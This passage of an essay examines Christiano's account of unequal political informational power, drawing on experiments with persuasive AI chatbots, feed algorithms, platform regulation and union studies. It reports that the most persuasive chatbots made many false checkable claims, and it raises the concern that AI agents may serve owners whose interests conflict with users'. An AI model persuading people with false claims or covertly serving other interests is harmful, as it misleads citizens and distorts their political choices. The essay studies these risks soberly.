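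In Lin's experiments the chatbots used emotional appeals less often than facts, and with less success, so misleading information is probably a greater danger in conversation than emotional manipulation. Hackenburg's most persuasive chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven were wrong. Hardly anyone could check that many in nine minutes, but a transport economist would probably recognise some false claims about traffic that a driver would accept.

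Chatbots can also use facts to correct mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued against common misconceptions about economics by defending the consensus among academic economists. The researchers instructed it not to deceive anyone or make up evidence. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased, so suspicion of chatbots can also stop people from accepting accurate information. Greater accuracy doesn't always make a chatbot less persuasive. Hackenburg's team trained some models to imitate successful conversations, which raised the accurate share of their claims by nearly five percentage points and left their persuasiveness about the same.

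### From experiments to elections

Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In the American experiment, the share of participants who intended to vote for Kamala Harris rose by 2.1 points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported her, and the share for Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with a chatbot that supported him. The chatbots also made each candidate's existing supporters say they were somewhat more likely to vote, an effect that does not require changing anyone's beliefs.

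An effect of two votes per hundred people is about twenty times the chance that Christiano probably had in mind in his example of ten million recommendations. But a recommendation takes a second to read, while these conversations took about eight minutes. More than 2,500 voters would have to change sides to reverse the expected majority of 5,000 in the congestion charge referendum. If two in every hundred conversations switched a voter, a campaign would need over 125,000 conversations. If they took place a month before the vote and only a third of the effect survived, as in Lin's follow-up, it would need about 375,000.

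A machine could easily hold that many conversations, but it is uncertain whether voters would take part. Nature Asia (2025) notes that Lin's participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Hackenburg's were paid crowd-workers. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a political chatbot, and they also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot.

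According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, and campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to exchange messages with voters. AI could therefore reach many voters, but its wide use doesn't show how many it has persuaded. Heavy use might leave most opinions unchanged, or push them in opposite directions that cancel out. Campaign spending on AI isn't good evidence of persuasion either, since campaigns have often paid for advertising that did very little.

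AI's skill at persuasion is no longer much of a limit on its influence. That 2026 paper compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. In written conversation, the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

It is harder to say who benefits. Christiano assumes that effective political communication is expensive and that the better-off will therefore dominate it. Yet Hackenburg's team raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A drivers' union could afford such a system, just as the car dealers' association could. Finding and reaching the right voters would still cost money. The largest AI companies also have training methods that others lack. For example,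 two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect.

### Who is easiest to move?

Christiano's argument also requires that people with little political knowledge, especially those with little say at work, are easier to manipulate than others. None of the four large experiments on feeds and chatbots breaks down its main results by political knowledge or occupation. Their closest evidence gives his prediction little support but is too weak to refute it.

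Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences on any of the traits they had planned to compare, and concluded that no demographic group was disproportionately affected. But with only a few hundred people in each condition, they could have missed a moderate difference. Gauthier's sample was also too small for reliable comparisons between groups, but it suggests that the X algorithm mainly moved Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed. The users who began on the chronological feed, where the political effects appeared, were more likely than the rest to have a college education (63 per cent against 56) and to use X for serious news. These advantages did not prevent the effects, although the experiment cannot show which users in the group changed.

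Lin and colleagues ran an exploratory search for traits that predicted larger effects. They tested education, income and interest in politics, among others, but not political knowledge or occupation. In Canada the most important trait was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more shifted more. In Poland it was age, and older people shifted less. Neither trait is a good measure of power at work, since a lawyer who relies on AI every day might be easier to persuade than a night cleaner who distrusts it.

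Their result that best supports Christiano's view comes from a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on the measure, those whom the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those urged to vote no. The equivalent gap in the presidential experiment was only 2.9 points. One explanation is that people are easier to move on topics they know little about. But the larger figure also excludes everyone with a strong opinion, and party loyalty makes views of Trump and Harris harder to change. Even if knowledge explains the difference between the experiments, they compare topics and don't show that some citizens are easier to move than others, since most lawyers probably know no more about psychedelics than most drivers do.

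A chatbot's effect on a group depends on how many of its members use it for politics, as well as how easily they are swayed. Suppose a political conversation with a chatbot moves a typical driver four points and a typical employer two, but only 10 per cent of drivers ever have one, compared with 30 per cent of employers. The average shift is then 0.4 points among drivers and 0.6 among employers. Christiano's prediction is more plausible for feeds and advertisements, which reach people who don't seek out politics. He expects employees to depend on whatever catches their attention, and feeds are designed to attract attention.

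A direct test of Christiano's hypothesis would measure people's political knowledge and their say at work, then show them both sound and misleading messages. The hypothesis predicts that the less informed are worse at telling the sound messages from the misleading ones. Finding that they changed their views more overall would not be enough to support it, because someone who knows little about a congestion charge has good reason to change her mind when she hears an accurate fact about it, while an expert who already knew the fact does not.

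## Which reforms would protect citizens, and what stands in their way?

At the end of his 2022 paper, Christiano suggests that governments could require platforms to show everyone some diversity of opinion, strengthen the informational power of worse-off citizens, and help a wider range of associations pay for political communication. He has concentrated on informational power, which he hopes to increase by changing how people work.

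### Rules for platforms

A diversity rule would require platforms such as Facebook to design their algorithms so that every user sees some opposing views. Christiano compares it to the Fairness Doctrine, which the US Federal Communications Commission applied to broadcasters from 1949 to 1987. Broadcasters had to cover controversial public issues and give opposing views a reasonable hearing. A radio station that attacked a congestion charge could not ignore the charge's supporters, though it did not have to give them equal time.

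Christiano thinks platforms could do something similar without great difficulty. In the United States, the bigger obstacle is the constitutional protection of free speech. The Supreme Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, a shortage that websites don't face. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed, under its own content standards, are protected expression. A state may not override those choices just to get a better balance of views. The majority left open whether this protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour, so a rule requiring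 diverse views might survive for feeds that use them.

Someone would also have to decide which views count. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that algorithmic governance makes it harder for those with power to justify that power without taking sides between rival values. A platform that balances posts about the congestion charge must decide whether a baseless claim that the charge causes cancer deserves a place beside the air-quality data. Christiano also mentions a milder remedy, in which platforms warn users about content that seems highly manipulative and dubious. Warnings leave the message in place, but they help only users who trust the platform's judgment.

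European law does more to restrict targeting than to balance opinions. Regulation 2024/900, most of which took effect in October 2025, lets advertisers use personal data to target online political ads only if people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to this use. It bans profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Each ad must carry a label naming the sponsor and, where relevant, whoever controls the sponsor, which would make it harder for the car dealers' association to hide behind Drivers for Fair Roads. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU as the rules took effect. Their withdrawal makes microtargeting harder, but it also deprives unions and small parties of a cheap way to reach people.

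The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. That option may not help people who already follow accounts the algorithm led them to, as happened in the experiment on X. A driver who does not know that his feed leaves out news about air quality also has little reason to change it.

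### Learning politics at work

Christiano would also make citizens harder to manipulate. He proposes improving schools in poorer neighbourhoods, which he thinks the United States has neglected, and making workplaces democratic.

Christiano bases his case for workplace reform on what he calls the complementarity hypothesis, that political democracy and fairness in economic life support each other. In his 2019 article, he suggests that the same principle of equal power may justify both, but he mainly explores a practical connection: workers who have a say in their firms may become more effective citizens. Downs thought the division of labour made unequal political power unavoidable. Christiano answers that the division of labour is a product of politics, so politics can change it. Workers could gain a voice through unions, through ownership with rights of control, or through seats on company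 boards, which German law requires in firms with more than 2,000 workers.

Suppose the drivers at the delivery firm elect two members of its board. Before voting on whether to replace the old vans, the two members must find out which vans the congestion charge exempts and what the council might change next year. They explain this to the other drivers, who mention it at home, so everyone gains free information. If there is a union, it can employ experts whose advice the drivers can use as a shortcut. The drivers also get practice arguing about a decision that affects their pay.

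The political theorist Carole Pateman had already argued that workplace democracy encourages political participation, an idea that *Spillover effect of workplace democracy* (2022) calls the "spillover thesis". Christiano says Pateman emphasised workers' sense that they can make a difference, while he emphasises their ability to handle information. He adds that the union or firm must be genuinely democratic. A driver whose union leaders decide everything may learn little more than one who takes orders from a manager.

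Christiano goes further and argues that people have a right to take part in running their workplaces. Often society only has to leave people free to pursue a benefit. Once it has educated someone and left her free to take a job, it can hold her responsible for the job she ends up with. Information is different because people may not know that they lack it. Nobody blames children, for example, for failing to educate themselves. A driver may likewise not know what he is missing, yet he has a deep interest in being able to take part in politics effectively. Christiano concludes that the freedom to look for information is not enough, and that the driver has a right to working conditions that supply it.

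This argument gives society a reason to bring information to the driver, but not necessarily through his job, since schools and public broadcasters could provide some of it. Christiano's best reply is that a man who doesn't know what he is missing will not sign up for an evening class, but he will pay attention to a vote about his own van. That is a good reason to start with the workplace, but it makes the right depend on evidence that participation at work informs people better than the alternatives would. Workplace participation also does little for pensioners, carers and unemployed people, who have the same interest in political equality and would benefit only if friends and relatives passed on what they learned at work.

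### What the union studies found

Most of the evidence concerns unions, and the political scientist David Macdonald has tested their effect on political knowledge most directly. According to Pacific Standard's *Union Membership Boosts Political Knowledge*, he studied about 4,800 Americans, half of them union members and half non-members matched on traits such as race, gender and education. He compared their answers to 41 questions, including how long a senator's term lasts and which party is more likely to support government-run health insurance. Non-members with no more than a high-school diploma answered 4.7 fewer questions correctly than college graduates. For union members the gap was 3.1 questions, 34 per cent smaller.

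Union members also discussed politics at work more often, as Christiano's account predicts. But the gain is less than two questions out of 41, and people who are already curious about politics may be more likely to join.

Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit examined whether unions influence their members' views on trade. In *Informed Preferences?* (2016), a summary for the American Journal of Political Science, they describe a survey of more than 4,000 workers in 12 industries. They scored each union's support for protectionism using its lobbying and official statements. Members of more protectionist unions were more protectionist themselves, while non-members in the same industries showed no such pattern.

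In the full article, *Informed Preferences?* (2017), Kim and Margalit estimate that at most a quarter of the apparent union effect comes from protectionist workers choosing protectionist unions. If this self-selection explained the effect, the pattern should have been stronger in states with "right-to-work" laws, where unions cannot make workers pay dues as a condition of employment and membership is more of a choice. Kim and Margalit found no systematic difference between these states and others.

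They also studied what happened when the United Auto Workers dropped its opposition to a trade agreement with Korea. Union members became less protectionist, but non-members in the car industry did not. This is good evidence that workers use their union as a shortcut in forming opinions. Christiano cites the research to show that union members are better informed about economic issues, but the trade results support a narrower conclusion, because workers who change their minds when their union does may be acting on good information only if the union has good information.

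Politicians may also pay more attention to poorer citizens where unions are strong. *Reducing unequal representation* (Becher and Stegmueller, 2021) compared votes in the US House of Representatives with the views of 223,000 survey respondents. An increase of one standard deviation in a district's union membership made legislators about six to eight percentage points more responsive to the poor. In districts with relatively strong unions, legislators responded about equally to rich and poor.

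An earlier version, *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019), explains how Becher and Stegmueller tried to show that unions caused the difference. They used mining employment in the 1950s to predict union membership more than five decades later. Geology largely determined where the mines were, almost all of them had unions, and union membership then spread to other local industries. The method works only if old mining districts have no other feature that makes politicians more responsive to the poor, which is hard to check.

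In 2019 Christiano wrote that unions seemed to have this effect through voting, not primarily by funding campaigns, but Becher and Stegmueller found that unions have it through campaign contributions and by influencing which party's candidate wins. Their study is therefore clearer evidence for helping worse-off groups pay for politics than for the idea that unions make workers harder to manipulate.

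Studies that follow the same people over time find that unions have less influence on their members' politics. In *Turning No Tides*, Hadziabdic used such data from Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Joining a union moved the average wage earner slightly to the left but no longer changed the party preferences of working-class members. *The wind of no change* (2024) reports the same result for Germany and the United Kingdom, where unions mainly attracted people who already shared their politics. *A Switch or a Process?* (2020) also found that differences in who joins mattered more than the influence of membership among Swiss and British workers.

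These null results concern preferences, not knowledge. A driver could learn from his union which councillors support an exemption for shift workers and still vote for the party he has always chosen. But the results are a reason for caution about studies that compare members with non-members at a single point in time, as Macdonald's main comparison does.

Jirjahn and Le (2024) studied German works councils, which employees elect to represent them within a firm. They found that workers were more interested in politics when they had a council, even after accounting for stable differences between individuals, although the results differed between men and women. Interest in politics may lead people to learn more, but it can also make them more partisan. None of this research tested whether participation at work helps people recognise a misleading message.

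### Who decides what citizens' interests are?

In his 2019 article, Christiano raises a puzzle about his own proposal. If power is the ability to get what one wants, an observer could measure a citizen's power by how far politicians do what the citizen wants. But information can change what the citizen wants. To say that the citizen lacks power because he is badly informed, the observer seems to need to judge what his real interests are. Making that judgment may conflict with Christiano's view that democracy should be impartial between a wide range of values.

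Suppose a worker opposes a congestion charge, joins a union and then supports the charge. An economist might say that he now understands his interests, while his neighbour might say that the union has persuaded him to adopt its politics. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (Matzat and Schmeißer, 2023) gives the neighbour's view some support. It links union elections at American workplaces to campaign donations between 1980 and 2016, and finds that unionisation shifted donations by both workers and managers towards Democrats. A Republican could reasonably suspect that a plan to strengthen unions is meant to help Democrats.

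The puzzle is especially awkward for Christiano because he wants citizens to choose society's aims. Experts who decided what citizens would want if they knew more would be making that choice for them.

Christiano replies to the narrower worry that his proposal favours economic issues. He says it leaves employees free to hold different views and allows many forms of worker participation. The legal organisation of economic life already matters to most people, so the proposal does not force a new subject on them. He doubts it would crowd out questions of morality, religion or education, and expects the skills people gain to help them think about other issues too.

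These are reasonable points, but they don't explain how to tell that somebody is badly informed about his interests. A better answer starts from Christiano's remark that schools can teach things that are useful for very different aims. One can test whether the driver can find out whom the charge exempts, which party proposed the exemption and whether a chart compares similar weeks, without deciding whether he should support the charge. Macdonald's questions come close to this standard, but a change of opinion like that of the car workers doesn't meet it. The null results on party preferences help Christiano's case because they suggest that unions don't simply convert working-class members to their politics.

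Somebody must still choose the questions for a test of what citizens know. A driver who knows a lot about vans and taxes might know little about abortion law, so a test about transport would overstate how much he knows. But people who disagree about which facts matter can agree to include both sets, whereas no similar compromise would settle what the driver ought to want.

### Paying for political communication

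Better-informed workers would still hear most often from groups that can afford to reach them. Christiano therefore wants more legal protection for people who try to organise unions, so that working people's associations can answer wealthy groups' campaigns. He also mentions public vouchers, which the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed. In Christiano's version, citizens could spend the vouchers only on associations that represent their interests.

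The effect of vouchers would depend heavily on how many people used them. If the clean-air city gave each of its 500,000 adults a $20 voucher and everyone spent it, associations would receive $10 million. If only 5 per cent did, they would receive $500,000, and a car dealers' association with a million dollars could still outspend them all. Vouchers could widen the gap between citizens if the people who spent them were mostly well off.

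The closest thing to a test is in Seattle, which since 2017 has given residents four $25 vouchers for each regular city election to donate to participating candidates. Only a small minority of eligible residents used them in the early elections. The programme funds candidates, so it doesn't test whether people would be more willing to support a tenants' group or a union. But Christiano's own account gives reason to expect low use, since people who know little about politics may not see what a voucher could do for them.

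Unions could encourage members to use vouchers, but they have lost most of their reach in the United States. Pacific Standard reports that membership fell from 35 per cent of workers in the early 1950s to less than 11 per cent in 2016. Christiano blames the decline on political decisions more than economic inefficiency, and notes that northern European economies have done well with powerful unions. He cites research indicating that most American workers would like to join a union. He concedes that the evidence on whether worker participation harms productivity is inconclusive.

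If the decline is political, workers need political power to win the laws that would give them more of it. Christiano expects the employers who would lose control to be the best informed and best funded. Disadvantaged groups have won such reforms before, as African Americans did with the Voting Rights Act, but they needed allies who already had power.

### Agents that work for citizens

Christiano does not discuss chatbots or AI agents, so applying his strategies to them extends his view. A chatbot could help with informational power by making searching easier. The renter who stayed at home because she expected too little from a $40 viewing would have gone for $5, and would have discovered what she was missing. Likewise, a driver who would never read the council's report on the congestion charge might ask a chatbot about it, but only if he thought of asking.

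An AI agent could tell the driver about the council's vote on shift workers, or point out a misleading chart in his feed, without waiting for him to ask. Some writers on AI and democracy propose agents that would work only for the citizen, protecting him from manipulation and helping him pursue his goals. They distinguish this from helping him decide what his goals should be. The distinction matters for the neutrality puzzle, because an agent that chooses which news is in his interest must already rely on some account of his interests. He should be able to see and correct that account.

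The agent's owner might not share the driver's aims. Lazar suggests that agents could eventually mediate between people and all the digital technology they use. A company that ran such an agent could filter much more than a feed, and if advertisers paid for the service, the driver would depend on an adviser whose interests conflict with his own. Wealthier citizens might buy agents that are more loyal to them. One response, based on Christiano's funding strategy, is to let people spend vouchers on agents run by unions or other associations they trust. Members would use such an agent as a shortcut, and they would need some way to hold the association responsible for the agent's advice.

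Even a loyal agent could not provide everything Christiano hopes people will gain from democracy at work. If it argued with the delivery firm's board on the driver's behalf, he might get a better exemption for his van but no practice in debate. AI could also undermine the workplace strategy by taking the driver's job, since a right to a say at work would then do little for him.
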